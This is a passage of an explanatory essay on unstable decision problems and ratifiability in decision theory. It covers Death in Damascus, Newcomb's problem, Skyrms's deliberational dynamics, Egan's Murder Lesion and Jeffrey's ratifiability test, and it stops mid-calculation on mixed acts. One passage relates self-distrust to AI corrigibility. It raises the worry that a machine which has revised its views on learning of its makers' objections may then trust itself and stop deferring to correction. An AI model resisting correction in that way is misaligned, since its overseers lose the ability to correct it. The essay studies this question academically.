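# Unstable Decision Problems and Ratifiability as Models of Self-Distrust

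## What is an unstable decision problem, and why would it model self-distrust?

Decision theory studies how a rational agent should choose when it is uncertain what its choice will lead to. In most problems that decision theorists discuss, the agent can pick the best option and stay content with it, at least until new information arrives from outside. In an unstable decision problem, the agent cannot stay content with any option, because becoming confident that it will take one gives it a reason to think another would be better.

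Philosophers have argued about such problems since 1978, mostly to test rival theories of rational choice. The problems also resemble the more familiar case of a person who has grounds to think that his verdict will be wrong, whatever it turns out to be. Such self-distrust is awkward for decision theory because decision theorists ordinarily start from the agent's own best judgment and work out what it would be rational to do given that judgment.

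### The man who met Death

The standard example comes from Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says he is coming for the man tomorrow. Terrified, the man buys a camel that night and rides to Aleppo, where Death knocks on his door the next day. The man protests that he thought Death would be looking for him in Damascus. Death explains that he had looked surprised because he already knew he was to find the man in Aleppo. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, identifies the story as a variant of one in Somerset Maugham's play *Sheppey* (1933) and mentions versions set in other cities that go back to the ninth century and probably earlier.

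Gibbard and Harper then add the details that make it a decision problem. Death works from an appointment book that lists times and places, and a person dies if and only if the book lists the city he is in at that time. The entries are made weeks ahead from highly reliable predictions. The man knows all this, and knows that the book has an entry for him tomorrow. He would therefore take his being in Aleppo as strong evidence that the entry reads "Aleppo", and likewise for Damascus. But the entry is already written when he starts to deliberate, so his choice of city cannot affect where Death will be.

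Decision theorists describe a case like this in terms of acts, states and outcomes. Acts are what the agent can do. States are the ways the world might be that determine what each act leads to, here the two possible entries in the book. Each pairing of an act with a state gives an outcome, and the outcome's utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants it. Suppose survival has utility 100 and death has utility 0, and Death's prediction is correct with probability 0.99, whichever city the man ends up in.

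| | The book reads "Damascus" | The book reads "Aleppo" |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 100 |
| Go to Aleppo | 100 | 0 |

Other writers use different numbers. In *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, Khan (2023) makes survival worth 10 and subtracts 1 for the journey. Yudkowsky and Soares note in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) that the story can be made into a decision problem in many ways. In their version, fleeing costs $1,000 and Death always predicts the choice correctly. A penalty for travel makes Damascus slightly better, other things equal. The table above omits this penalty, so only Death's location distinguishes the two cities.

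### Efficacy and news value

An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Those probabilities have to reflect the act somehow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he had better not study. He has forgotten that studying raises his chance of passing. An act can bear on a state by influencing it, as studying does, or by being evidence of it without influencing it. For example, if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some evidence that the next toss will land heads too, though the first toss has no effect on the second.

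Gibbard and Harper define a separate kind of expected utility for each relation. The news value of an act, V, is the value you would expect on learning that you perform it:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)

The sum runs over the states S. P(S | A) is the probability of the state given the act, and u(A, S) is the utility of the outcome that the two produce together. Causal expected utility, U, drops the condition:

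U(A) = Σ P(S) × u(A, S)

Here the states must be ones the agent cannot influence, and their probabilities are the ones he assigns now. Gibbard and Harper begin their paper with the idea behind U, that a person weighing a major decision should ask what would happen if he performed each act. Causal decision theory is the rule of maximising U, and evidential decision theory is the rule of maximising V.

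If the man learned that he was going to be in Aleppo, he would give himself a 0.01 chance of survival, so V(Aleppo) = 0.01 × 100 = 1. By the same calculation, V(Damascus) is also 1. U depends on how likely he thinks each entry in the book is, which depends on what he expects himself to do. Suppose he is 90 per cent sure that he will go to Aleppo. Then the probability that the book reads "Aleppo" is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892, so U is 89.2 for staying in Damascus and 10.8 for going to Aleppo. If he is 90 per cent sure that he will stay, U is 10.8 for staying and 89.2 for going.

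The best-known case in which U and V favour different acts is Newcomb's problem, devised by the physicist William Newcomb and published by the philosopher Robert Nozick in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted that you would take both.

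With the same 0.99 reliability, and counting a dollar as a unit of utility, taking one box has a news value of 990,000 and taking both has a news value of 11,000. U always ranks taking both boxes exactly 1,000 higher, because the money is already in the opaque box or it is not. The U figures themselves vary with the person's confidence about what he will do. Someone 90 per cent sure of taking one box should put U at 892,000 for one box and 893,000 for two, while someone 90 per cent sure of taking both should put it at 108,000 and 109,000. Growing surer of taking both boxes is bad news, but as Armendt points out, it gives a person no reason to prefer taking one, and so Newcomb's problem is stable. The man in Damascus, by contrast, gets a reason to prefer the other option as he grows surer of either one.

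A decision problem is unstable when, whichever option you become confident you will take, some other option then looks better, meaning higher in U. The word "unstable" is Gibbard and Harper's. Hare and Hedden (2015), in *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, use "Decision Dependence" for the broader claim that what a person ought to do, given his beliefs, sometimes depends on what he believes he will do. Instability can arise without a supernatural predictor. In Matching Pennies, two players each show a coin, and the first wins if the sides match while the second wins if they differ. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, each player is good at anticipating the other. If the first player is about to show heads, he has reason to think that his opponent will show tails, and so reason to wish he were showing tails himself.

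All of this assumes that someone can have degrees of belief about what he will decide while he is still deciding. The philosopher Isaac Levi denied this, arguing that deliberation crowds out prediction. If he was right, the man has no probability of going to Aleppo while he is still making up his mind, and the calculation that uses 90 per cent cannot be done. James Joyce, a defender of causal decision theory, replied that a deliberating agent may sensibly assign probabilities to any event, including her own acts. Joyce's position seems to fit this story better, since a man saddling a camel at midnight surely has some idea where he will be in the morning.

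### Wrong more often than chance

In *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, Egan and Elga (2005) distinguish two kinds of bad news that a person might receive about one of his own faculties. He might learn that it is unreliable, meaning that it does not track the truth particularly well, or that it is anti-reliable, meaning that it tends to get things wrong. They hold that the two call for very different responses.

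Someone who is often wrong may be merely unreliable, or he may be anti-reliable, meaning that his settling on an answer is evidence against it. A person who guesses the winning number in a lottery of a thousand tickets will be wrong 99.9 per cent of the time, but he is merely unreliable, because his guess is not evidence for or against any ticket. A weather forecaster who is wrong nine days in ten about whether it will rain is anti-reliable, and an onlooker could be right nine days in ten by predicting the opposite.

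The man in Damascus is anti-reliable in this sense. Treat his choice of city as an answer to the question "where will I be safe?", and the answer is wrong 99 times in 100. The instability comes from exactly this. Let r be the probability that Death predicts correctly and p the man's probability that he will go to Aleppo. A little algebra gives the amount by which staying beats going:

U(stay) − U(go) = 100 × (2r − 1) × (2p − 1)

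When r is 0.99, the more confident the man is that he will go to Aleppo, the more reason he has to go to Damascus, and vice versa. When r is 0.5, Death is guessing, so the difference is zero whatever the man expects to do, and the problem is not unstable. When r is below 0.5, the sign of the difference flips, and confidence that he will go to either city becomes a reason to go there.

You can correct for another person's anti-reliability by believing the opposite of what they tell you, but the man cannot correct for his own this way. Death predicted his final choice, so if he notices that he is leaning towards Aleppo and switches to Damascus, he should expect Death to be in Damascus. An acquaintance who saw him ride off to Aleppo could bet at long odds that Death was there and expect to win. The man has the same evidence as the acquaintance but cannot use it to choose a safe city.

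### What exactly does he distrust?

"I expect to be wrong" can be about several things, and the arguments differ for each. It can be about a present belief. A doctor at the end of a double shift works out a dose, then wonders whether she was too tired to get it right and whether she should go on believing the figure. There may be limits to such doubt. Egan and Elga prove bounds on how mistaken a person can reasonably think he is about a given subject. The anti-expert, who believes a claim when it is false and fails to believe it when it is true, strains those bounds.

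The man expects his present choice to go wrong. As far as the story goes, he has no false beliefs. He knows how the book works, how accurate it is, and how poor his chances are in either city. If he rides to Aleppo thinking "I shall probably die there", he will very likely be right. So the story does not automatically apply to people who doubt their own beliefs.

A person can also distrust a choice he will make later. Someone who knows he will want to drive home drunk from a party leaves his car keys with his wife before he goes. White (2020), in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, argues that imperfect agents have responsibilities of self-management, and that meeting them seems to require taking account of how they are predictably liable to go wrong. He defends this against the objection that treating one's own voluntary conduct as something to predict is a way of dodging responsibility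 for it. The drinker's position is much easier than that of the man in Damascus, because his judgment is sound in the afternoon and he can treat the evening's choice as one more fact about the world to plan around. The man in Damascus has no sound earlier judgment to rely on, because he distrusts the choice he is making now.

The comparison attracts people because the man knows before choosing that whichever city he settles on, the other will then look better, and that more thinking will not change this. Some writers on AI have wanted a machine that thinks about itself in a similar way. A corrigible machine is one that tolerates or assists its makers' attempts to correct it or shut it down. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes a machine that would regard its own high estimate of an action's utility as possibly "dangerously mistaken" and check with its programmers before acting.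 But a machine that learns of its makers' objections will ordinarily revise its views and then trust the revised ones. The article *updated deference* asks why such a machine would still expect its own reasoning to be bad after revising it, and offers Death in Damascus as a suggestively similar case.

Whether the similarity is more than suggestive depends on what an agent would have to be like to count as distrusting itself in the relevant way. Three conditions make a reasonable test for any decision theory, applied to an agent who follows it:

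- The agent coherently expects its considered judgment to be mistaken. "Coherently" means that its degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. A considered judgment is the conclusion it reaches after using all its evidence, including its evidence about itself.
- The agent defers, which is to say that it lets another's judgment or choice replace its own.
- It defers because of that expectation.

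Each condition can fail while the others look satisfied. An agent might be sure that it will err and carry on anyway. A passenger who lets a friend drive so that he can read has handed over a choice without doubting his own driving. A patient who follows her doctor's advice is a less clear case, but she usually does so because the doctor knows more. Once she has taken in the advice, her own considered judgment agrees with it, and she has no reason to expect that judgment to be mistaken.

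In Gibbard and Harper's story, the man in Damascus has nobody to hand his choice to, so the story can model only his expectation of error. To find out whether that expectation would lead a rational agent to defer, we have to add a delegate, a person or device that could choose the city for him.

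## What does causal decision theory do when no choice is stable?

A delegate's value to the man in Damascus depends on what he would do without one. That is hard to determine under causal decision theory, which ranks acts by U, because his U for each city depends on what he expects himself to do. The theory's defenders agree about the arithmetic and most of the practical advice, but they disagree about when a ranking is fit to act on and how much it matters that he will wish he had picked the other city.

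### How the ranking moves

Let x be the man's probability that he will go to Aleppo. Death predicts correctly 99 times in 100, so the man should put the probability that Death is in Aleppo at 0.99x + 0.01(1 − x), which comes to 0.01 + 0.98x. With survival worth 100 and death worth 0, as before:

U(stay) = 100 × (0.01 + 0.98x) = 1 + 98x

U(go) = 100 × (0.99 − 0.98x) = 99 − 98x

| x | U(stay) | U(go) |
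|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 |
| 0.25 | 25.5 | 74.5 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.75 | 74.5 | 25.5 |
| 1 | 99 | 1 |

If he is sure he will stay in Damascus, Aleppo's U is 98 higher than Damascus's. The gap shrinks as x rises, and once x passes 0.5, Damascus has the higher U. At x = 0.5, both cities have a U of 50 because U uses only his present probabilities for where Death is, and those are even. He still knows that his chance of surviving is 1 in 100 wherever he goes.

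Now suppose the journey makes both outcomes of going worth one point less. U(go) becomes 98 − 98x, and the cities tie where 1 + 98x = 98 − 98x, at x = 97/196, or about 0.495. The shift is small because each percentage point of confidence in going changes the difference in utility between the cities by nearly two points, so a drop of about half a percentage point offsets the journey's one-point loss.

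The journey to Aleppo is the only difference between the cities, but it doesn't settle the man's choice. If he decided to stay in Damascus to avoid the journey, he would become confident of staying, and Aleppo would then look better by 97 points. The instability would disappear only if the journey were nearly as bad as dying, lowering the value of going to Aleppo by more than 98 points. Damascus would then look better at every value of x.

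### Making up one's mind by degrees

In 1982, the philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a model of how a person should get from one value of x to the next, which he developed in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990). Harper's *Dynamic Deliberation* (1993) sets out the basics. A person's state of indecision is a set of probabilities for the acts she is considering. The value of the status quo is the average of those acts' utilities, weighted by these probabilities. She calculates U for each act, compares it with the value of the status quo, and adjusts her probabilities by some rule. Her new probabilities may change her beliefs about the world, in which case she calculates again.

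Skyrms says that a rule "seeks the good" if it raises the probability of an act only if that act is better than the status quo, and raises the total probability of all the acts that are better. At x = 0.9 the man's status quo is worth 0.9 × 10.8 + 0.1 × 89.2 = 18.64. Staying (89.2) is better than that and going (10.8) is worse, so any rule that seeks the good will lower x, by an amount that depends on the rule.

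The man could choose whichever option his first calculation ranks highest, without calculating further. Pacuit (2012), in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, gives Skyrms's argument against this. If further calculation has no downside, it would be incoherent for a person to stop while she thinks there is any chance that it will change her decision.

Pacuit also gives one of the rules that Skyrms studied, which comes from John Nash's work on games. Let c be the amount by which an act is better than the status quo, or zero if it is no better. An act with probability p then gets the new probability

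p′ = (k × p + c) / (k + C)

where C is the sum of c over all the acts, and k is an "index of caution". The larger k is, the more slowly the person moves. Here is what the rule does to x when the man starts out 90 per cent sure that he will go to Aleppo.

| Step | x, with k = 1 | x, with k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.013 | 0.528 |
| 2 | 0.990 | 0.513 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.506 |
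| 4 | 0.990 | 0.503 |

If he is only a little cautious, he swings forever between being nearly certain that he will stay and nearly certain that he will go, but with more caution his probability for each is close to 0.5 after a few steps.

If x changes continuously, it cannot swing back and forth. It falls when it is above 0.5 and rises when it is below, and it cannot cross 0.5 without reaching it, at which point he has no reason to move. Armendt notes that continuous rules that seek the good are certain to converge in Death in Damascus, as are stepwise rules whose revisions become gentler over time. So a man who changes his mind all night is overreacting to each calculation and could reach the tie by reacting less.

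The agent stops at a deliberational equilibrium, a state of belief about what he will do that further deliberation gives him no reason to change. According to Pacuit, all rules that seek the good share the same equilibria. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) argues that at least one equilibrium always exists if the acts and states are finite in number and the rule is continuous. His argument relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which any continuous map from a finite-dimensional, convex and compact space to itself maps at least one point to itself. But deliberation may not settle into an equilibrium even when one exists, and Armendt warns that a stable equilibrium is not guaranteed with more than two options.

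At x = 0.5, the man regards the two cities as equally good, so he still has to break the tie, perhaps by leaving through whichever gate is nearer. Armendt advises anyone who recognises this kind of problem to skip the deliberation and just pick.

### Acting before the tie

Suppose the man stops thinking at x = 0.6, when his U is 59.8 for staying and 40.2 for going. Armendt holds that he should then stay. This view, which Armendt calls unadorned causal decision theory, ranks the acts at every moment by the person's beliefs at that moment. The rational act is whichever one ranks highest when deliberation ends, whether he stops because he is tired, has other things to do, or has reached equilibrium. Someone might object that the theory's recommendations keep changing. Armendt replies that an adviser who changes his advice as relevant news comes in is different from one who wavers for no visible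 reason.

Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, distinguishes evaluating acts from acting on the evaluation. A person must always evaluate acts by her current U. She may act on the result only if it uses all her available evidence about what her acts are likely to cause and is consistent with her being confident that she will do what maximises U. The man who stops at 0.6 meets neither condition. He has just noticed that he prefers Damascus, but he has not used this as evidence that he will stay there and hence that Death is there. He also thinks he is less likely to perform the act he ranks highest than the alternative. At the tie he meets both conditions, the second trivially, because either act maximises U.

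Arntzenius also wants the agent to be at equilibrium, but he argues for this from regret. He starts from what he calls Piaf's maxim, after Edith Piaf's song "Non, je ne regrette rien": anyone who can tell in advance that she will regret her decision is not fully rational. His example, adapted from one by Andy Egan, is Johnny, who has a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing it is worth 10 to Johnny if he is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. Johnny thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that he is one, so pressing has a U of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9. But he also thinks that 90 per cent of the people who would press in his position are psychopaths. Once he decides to press, and before he acts, he must raise his own chance to 0.9, so U falls to −89 and he regrets the decision. If he instead decides not to press, he becomes sure that he is not a psychopath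 and regrets that decision too.

Arntzenius responds by changing what counts as a decision. He tentatively adopts the view that making a mixed decision is just having certain probabilities for one's own acts at the end of rational deliberation. Decision theory then assesses those probabilities instead of the acts, which he admits is "odd, to say the least". Johnny's deliberation ends when he thinks there is a 1 in 11 chance that he is a psychopath, because pressing is then worth exactly 0, the same as not pressing. (Arntzenius prints 9 in 110 instead of 1 in 11, which does not quite produce a tie.) His probability of pressing is then about 0.10. Arntzenius adds that an ideally rational person would be at equilibrium all along, and that describing deliberation in successive steps only helps us see that an equilibrium exists.

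This protects the agent from regret only in a narrow sense. The man in Damascus has no reason to regret having had even probabilities, but once he knows which city he is in tomorrow, he will have reason to wish he were elsewhere. Armendt accepts that a person may rationally choose an act he knows he will regret, because U at the time of choice already captures what makes an act worth choosing, and every act in an unstable problem would bring some regret anyway. According to Armendt, Joyce took the same position in a 2012 article.

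Armendt and Joyce seem to have the stronger argument here. Joyce's 2009 slides formulate a strict rule against regret: you cannot rationally choose an act if you know you will regret choosing it once you do. In the Damascus case, the rule forbids choosing either city. Someone who accepts it must either say that the man will be irrational whatever he does, or follow Arntzenius and decline to judge what he does. Neither response is much help to a person who has to decide whether to travel.

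In practice, the three accounts differ less than this suggests. Joyce's requirement covers only evidence that a person can collect without giving anything up, so he too would let them stop early when thinking further would mean giving up a lot. When the payoffs and probabilities are uneven, the equilibrium can be hard to calculate. Armendt doubts that anyone could use Arntzenius's or Joyce's account to work through such problems without the shortcut of just picking, which he thinks is compatible with all three accounts.

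### What if Death can foresee how indecision ends?

In Skyrms's model, the man's indecision at the tie is worth 50, the average of two acts worth 50 each. Schwarz, in *Decision problems without equilibria*, objects that indecision may be worth much less than the average. He treats indecision as a state of mind that causes an act, as a decision does, but with chance determining which act. If Death can foresee which act will result, staying undecided makes the man no safer than choosing would.

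With the numbers used here, indecision is then worth 1. At x = 0.5, heading straight for either city still has a U of 50, because the man has no idea which one Death is in. Both acts are better than the status quo, so he has reason to leave the state where he would come to rest in Skyrms's model. But if he decides on a city, the other one looks better, so neither indecision nor either act is stable. Gibbard and Harper's original Death appears to have this power, since his book names the city where the man will be, however he gets there.

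In the standard case the objection makes no practical difference, because the man has the same 1 per cent chance of survival however he ends up in a city. It matters more in a version where Death always foresees the outcome of indecision but predicts straightforward decisions correctly only 60 per cent of the time. The man then has a 40 per cent chance of survival if he decides on a city and no chance if he dithers. Schwarz is tempted to say that the man should choose one, even though he will then think that the other city would have given him a 60 per cent chance.

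It might help to follow Arntzenius and treat indecision as just having certain beliefs about what one will do. Schwarz doubts this for two reasons. First, he wants decision theory to connect a person's beliefs and desires to behaviour, so that it could serve as an instruction for building an ideal agent, and an instruction that covers only the agent's beliefs about its behaviour is incomplete. Second, the problem returns if Death has a sister who kills anyone who ends up unsure what he will do. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, also argues that Arntzenius's treatment of many such cases depends on an incorrect calculation of expected utility. Plommer tentatively prefers Joyce's account.

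In the comments on Schwarz's post, a reader he addresses as Dmitri suggested that indecision should not be listed as an option. If it is, Dmitri argued, the theory gives it probability zero while dividing the man's confidence evenly between the cities, so it both forbids and requires indecision. Schwarz agreed that indecision is not a further option, but replied that any theory that offers it as the solution has to take its disadvantages into account, including those of being undecided in front of someone who can predict how the indecision will end.

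Schwarz lists several possible answers for problems that have no equilibrium: every option is forbidden, the theory gives no verdict, it is indeterminate which options are permitted, or some backup rule applies. He says he is not sure which is right. The lack of an equilibrium is less of a problem for unadorned causal decision theory than for the others, because Armendt never required the man to reach equilibrium before acting.

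### Murder Lesion

Egan thinks that cases like these refute causal decision theory. The best-known example in his *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2007) is the Murder Lesion. Mary is debating whether to shoot her rival Alfred. She values hitting him at 10, missing at −10, and not shooting at 0. She has practised, and thinks she would very probably hit him if she shot. But she also knows of a brain lesion that tends to cause both attempted murder and bad aim at the critical moment. Most people who shoot have it, so most of them miss.

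Joyce supplies probabilities for a version of the story. Thirty per cent of people have the lesion. Of those, 70 per cent would shoot, and all who shot would miss. Of the people without the lesion, 10 per cent would shoot, and none would miss. Before she deliberates, Mary thinks there is a 0.3 chance that she has the lesion, so shooting has a U of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. If she learned that she was going to shoot, she would raise that chance to 0.75, and the U of shooting would drop to −5. If she learned that she was going to refrain, she would lower the chance to 0.125, and the U of shooting would rise to 7.5.

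Egan objects that causal decision theory endorses Mary's shooting, since 4 is more than 0, when shooting is plainly irrational. Because the theory holds her unconditional beliefs fixed when it compares the acts, he says, it supports a general policy of doing things that one confidently expects to cause a worse outcome than the alternative. He concedes that some people do not share his intuition about Mary, but finds that almost everyone has it about pressing the button that kills psychopaths.

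Egan thinks the same fault appears in time-travel cases. Suppose you want to save a document that was lost in the fire at the library of Alexandria, and you have a time machine that cannot change the past. You could smuggle the document out before the fire or try to prevent the fire. Before you settle on a plan, you may well be confident that you would succeed if you tried to prevent it, because you have time, equipment and helpers. But the fire did happen, so if you do try, you will fail. Smuggling is obviously the better plan, and Egan objects that a theory cannot yield that verdict if it relies only on your unconditional beliefs about what would happen if you tried.

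Armendt answers the Murder Lesion with what he calls the Simple Response, which is that causal decision theory ranks acts by an agent's current beliefs, not the ones she started with. On Mary's initial beliefs, shooting ranks higher. That result makes her expect to shoot, and so to expect that she has the lesion and would miss. On these new beliefs, refraining ranks higher, as Egan thinks it should. Egan has taken a verdict that was correct for Mary's initial beliefs and applied it after those beliefs have changed.

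Armendt also suspects that Egan's intuition comes from stopping after that one step. If Mary takes another step, she will reason that someone who is going to refrain probably lacks the lesion, and shooting will look good again. Nobody has said why deliberation should end after the first step, so the intuition that refraining is the only rational choice is not very reliable evidence.

The Simple Response shows that causal decision theory does not require Mary to shoot regardless of what she comes to believe. But a weaker objection remains, which some readers will find almost as serious. At the tie, the theory permits her to shoot, even though she knows that shooting would be a sign that she will miss. Joyce accepts that she may shoot. Wedgwood, in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, instead calls Egan's counterexamples compelling and builds a rival theory to accommodate them. Ahmed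 (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that they add nothing to whatever case Newcomb's problem already provides against causal decision theory.

On Joyce's figures, Mary would regret refraining more than she would regret shooting. If she shoots, she will think she has made things 5 points worse than they would have been. If she refrains, she will think she has passed up 7.5 points. Foreseeable regret therefore does not explain why shooting seems irrational. If Egan is right that she should refrain, the reason has to be something else, such as the bad news that shooting would bring.

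The case also shows that defenders of equilibrium can agree on how the options rank but disagree on how likely Mary is to shoot. When she thinks there is a 50% chance that she has the lesion, shooting and refraining tie, and she may do either. The corresponding probability of shooting is 0.6 if she holds fixed how strongly shooting indicates the lesion, but 0.4 if she holds fixed how strongly the lesion disposes people to shoot. Joyce links the first approach to a belief that her choice is free of causes like the lesion, and the second to a belief that such causes partly produce it. He leans towards the second but says he has no principled argument for it.

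### Regret and error

An agent who can foresee regret seems to meet the first condition for self-distrust, which is that it coherently expects its considered judgment to be mistaken. Whether it does depends on which judgment would be mistaken.

The man who stops at x = 0.6 has not yet made a considered judgment that Damascus is better, because he leaves out evidence he has about himself, namely his tendency to act on his judgments. He seems a promising candidate because he acts on this judgment and can work out that he will then think Aleppo was better. But when he makes the judgment, he thinks there is a 59.8 per cent chance that Death is in Aleppo, so he expects to be right. He would expect to be wrong only if he expected to follow his own judgment, and then his x would be low and he would no longer judge Damascus better.

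At x = 0.5 the man has used that evidence, and he judges the two cities equally good. He has no reason to think this judgment mistaken. If a thousand men in his position could look in Death's book, we should expect about half of them to find "Aleppo" there. Joyce points out that when the man then picks a city, he is not judging it to be the better one. So before he chooses, he does not rank any option above the one he will pick.

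Once he knows that he is in Aleppo, he does prefer Damascus, rating it at 99 and Aleppo at 1. But his choice gave him new evidence about where Death is, and changing his mind on new evidence does not show that his earlier opinion was a mistake. One of Arntzenius's principles, *Weak Desire Reflection*, makes this distinction precise. It requires that, when only new evidence will change how much a person values something, the value she gives it now equal the average of the values she expects to give it later. Arntzenius supports the principle by imagining a friend who shares your beliefs and aims and then learns something he is not allowed to tell you. He argues that you should follow this friend's advice, and that your future self is such a friend.

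The man satisfies this principle. At x = 0.5, he thinks he is equally likely to come to value being in Aleppo at 1 or at 99. The average is 50, which is the value he gives it now. At x = 0.9, the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 99 = 10.8, which again matches his current value. If he thought his present view of Aleppo was mistaken, he would expect to revise it in a particular direction, and he does not.

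He expects whichever city he picks to be the wrong one, just as a shopper might be convinced that whichever supermarket queue he joins will be the slower one. The shopper's conviction may be well founded, but it gives him no reason, before he chooses, to think that the left queue is slower than the right. In the same way, the man can be 99 per cent sure that he will choose badly and still have no reason to revise his judgment that the cities are equally good.

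## What does ratifiability require, and what if no option meets it?

On Armendt's account, a person may act on a ranking that she knows she will reverse once she has decided. In the early 1980s, many philosophers wanted to forbid this by adding to causal decision theory a requirement that the chosen option be ratifiable. An option is ratifiable if it still looks at least as good as every alternative on the supposition that you have finally decided on it. Schwarz gives an example in *Back to ratificationism?* (2014). A predictor has filled a white box and a black box, and you may open one. You think the white box is equally likely to hold a million dollars or one dollar, so its U is 500,000.50, far more than the black box could contain. But if you decided to open the white box, you would be almost certain that the predictor had put one dollar in it and a thousand in the black box, so opening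 the white box is not ratifiable.

### Deciding and then acting

Ratifiability comes from Richard Jeffrey, whose book *The Logic of Decision* (1965) advised people to maximise V, the news value of their acts. Newcomb's problem convinced him that this advice was sometimes wrong. In the second edition (1983), he kept V but had the agent calculate it using "the probability matrix an agent thinks he would have" if he had finally decided on the act (quoted in Skyrms 1990, *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*). The agent should choose an act that has at least as high a V as every alternative when all are evaluated given a final decision to perform that act.

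The man in Damascus would therefore imagine having decided on Aleppo, and then compare how good it would be to go with how good it would be to stay. He can evaluate staying only if he could decide on Aleppo and still end up in Damascus, for example because his camel goes lame before he leaves. If deciding and acting were a single event, "staying, given that he has decided to go" would have probability zero, so its V would be undefined.

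This gap between deciding and acting also creates a problem. Suppose that Newcomb's predictor foresees what your hands will do, including any slips, and is right 99 per cent of the time whatever you have decided. Even after you had decided to take both boxes, V would still be 990,000 for taking one box and 11,000 for taking two, so you would be glad to learn that you had slipped and taken only one. Jeffrey introduced his test to rule out one-boxing, but in this case it would recommend it. He reported a case of this kind from Bas van Fraassen, in which a prisoner's partner in crime is his clone.

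Skyrms avoids the difficulty by comparing the acts in terms of U. Write U(B | A) for the causal expected utility that B would have if the agent learned that he was going to do A:

U(B | A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(B, S)

As before, the states S must be ones he cannot influence. Act A is ratifiable if and only if

U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A) for every alternative B.

U(A | A) is the same as V(A). So an act passes if its news value is at least as great as the U that each rival would have in the light of the same news. Joyce adds that the agent must suppose the choice to be irrevocable. With the 0.99 reliability used so far, the results are:

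| Supposed decision | U of carrying it out | U of doing the other thing | Ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 990,000 | 991,000 | No |
| Take both boxes | 11,000 | 10,000 | Yes |
| Stay in Damascus | 1 | 99 | No |
| Go to Aleppo | 1 | 99 | No |

In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable, because someone who has decided to do so expects the opaque box to be empty and prefers the thousand dollars to nothing.

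### When the test agrees with causal decision theory

Skyrms proves that following the ratifiability test cannot lead a person to an act that is irrational according to causal decision theory when she performs it. He assumes that the act stays ratifiable through the last stretch of deliberation, and that what each act indicates about the states changes only gradually. Once she is certain that she will do A, U(B) = U(B | A) for any act B. If some B were then better than A, it would already have been better, given A, shortly before, so A would not have been ratifiable.

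Some ratificationists also hoped that U and V would always agree by the time a person acts. Skyrms refutes this with the Nice Demon, who rewards you for doing what he predicted. You get 1 for Act 1 if he predicted it, 2 for Act 2 if he predicted it, and nothing if he predicted wrongly. You are certain that he has predicted correctly, and you think you are 90 per cent likely to do Act 1.

Both acts are ratifiable. V is 1 for Act 1 and 2 for Act 2, and deliberation doesn't change these values. U is 0.9 for Act 1 and 0.2 for Act 2. If you settle on Act 1, U becomes 1 for Act 1 and 0 for Act 2, so you have no reason to switch, even though V is still higher for Act 2.

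You can't coherently bring the two measures together by starting to doubt the demon, because you began by giving a mismatch no chance. A bettor could have got a bet on a mismatch from you for nothing, and could sell it back to you once you thought it had some chance of winning.

Skyrms also considers a person who knows that she will receive some evidence, update on it, and then choose an act with the highest U, and who knows how she would break any tie. She must already be certain that she will choose an act that is now ratifiable. In Newcomb's problem, she must be certain that she will take both boxes. V for taking one box is then undefined, so U and V cannot conflict.

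If no option is ratifiable, nobody can have all of this self-knowledge. In Skyrms's example, the Mean Demon takes 50 from you if he predicted Act 1 and you do it, and 100 if he predicted Act 2 and you do it. If you don't know how you would break ties, you can still be sure that you will maximise U, but only if your probabilities are exactly 2/3 for Act 1 and 1/3 for Act 2, which makes the two acts equally bad. The man in Damascus would need a probability of exactly 1/2 for each of his acts. With any other probabilities, he cannot coherently be certain that he will do what he judges best.

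Skyrms concludes that ratifiability is not the best way to deal with Newcomb's problem. Applying the test requires a list of states that the agent cannot influence, and anyone who has such a list can simply maximise U. He thinks the concept matters more for what it reveals about deliberation, self-knowledge and games. For example, when two players choose by the same policy in a symmetric game, the policy is ratifiable exactly when their both using it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

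### When no act passes

According to Raleigh's *A New Anti-Expertise Dilemma*, Jeffrey's advice for such cases was to reassess your beliefs and desires before choosing. He thought that seeming to have no ratifiable option was a sign that something was wrong with those beliefs or desires. Roy Sorensen later similarly held that no empirical evidence could make it rational for the man to believe that Death will be in whichever city he chooses.

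It is sensible to check, since few people ever face a predictor who is right 99 times in 100. But the man may find nothing wrong. His desire to live is coherent, and Death's record of predictions may be excellent. A weaker player at Matching Pennies is in much the same position, and he would be foolish to deny that his opponent can predict his moves just because this leaves him with no stable choice.

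Another answer is to give the man a new option. Armendt attributes to Harper, in a paper of 1986, the proposal that he toss a fair coin to choose the city. This is a mixed act, meaning that a chance device with set probabilities picks among the options. Suppose that Death can foresee that the man will toss a coin but not how it will land, and so is equally likely to have written either city in his book. Given the decision to toss:

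U(stay | toss) = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 100 = 50

U(go | toss) = 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50

U(toss | toss) = 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 50 = 50

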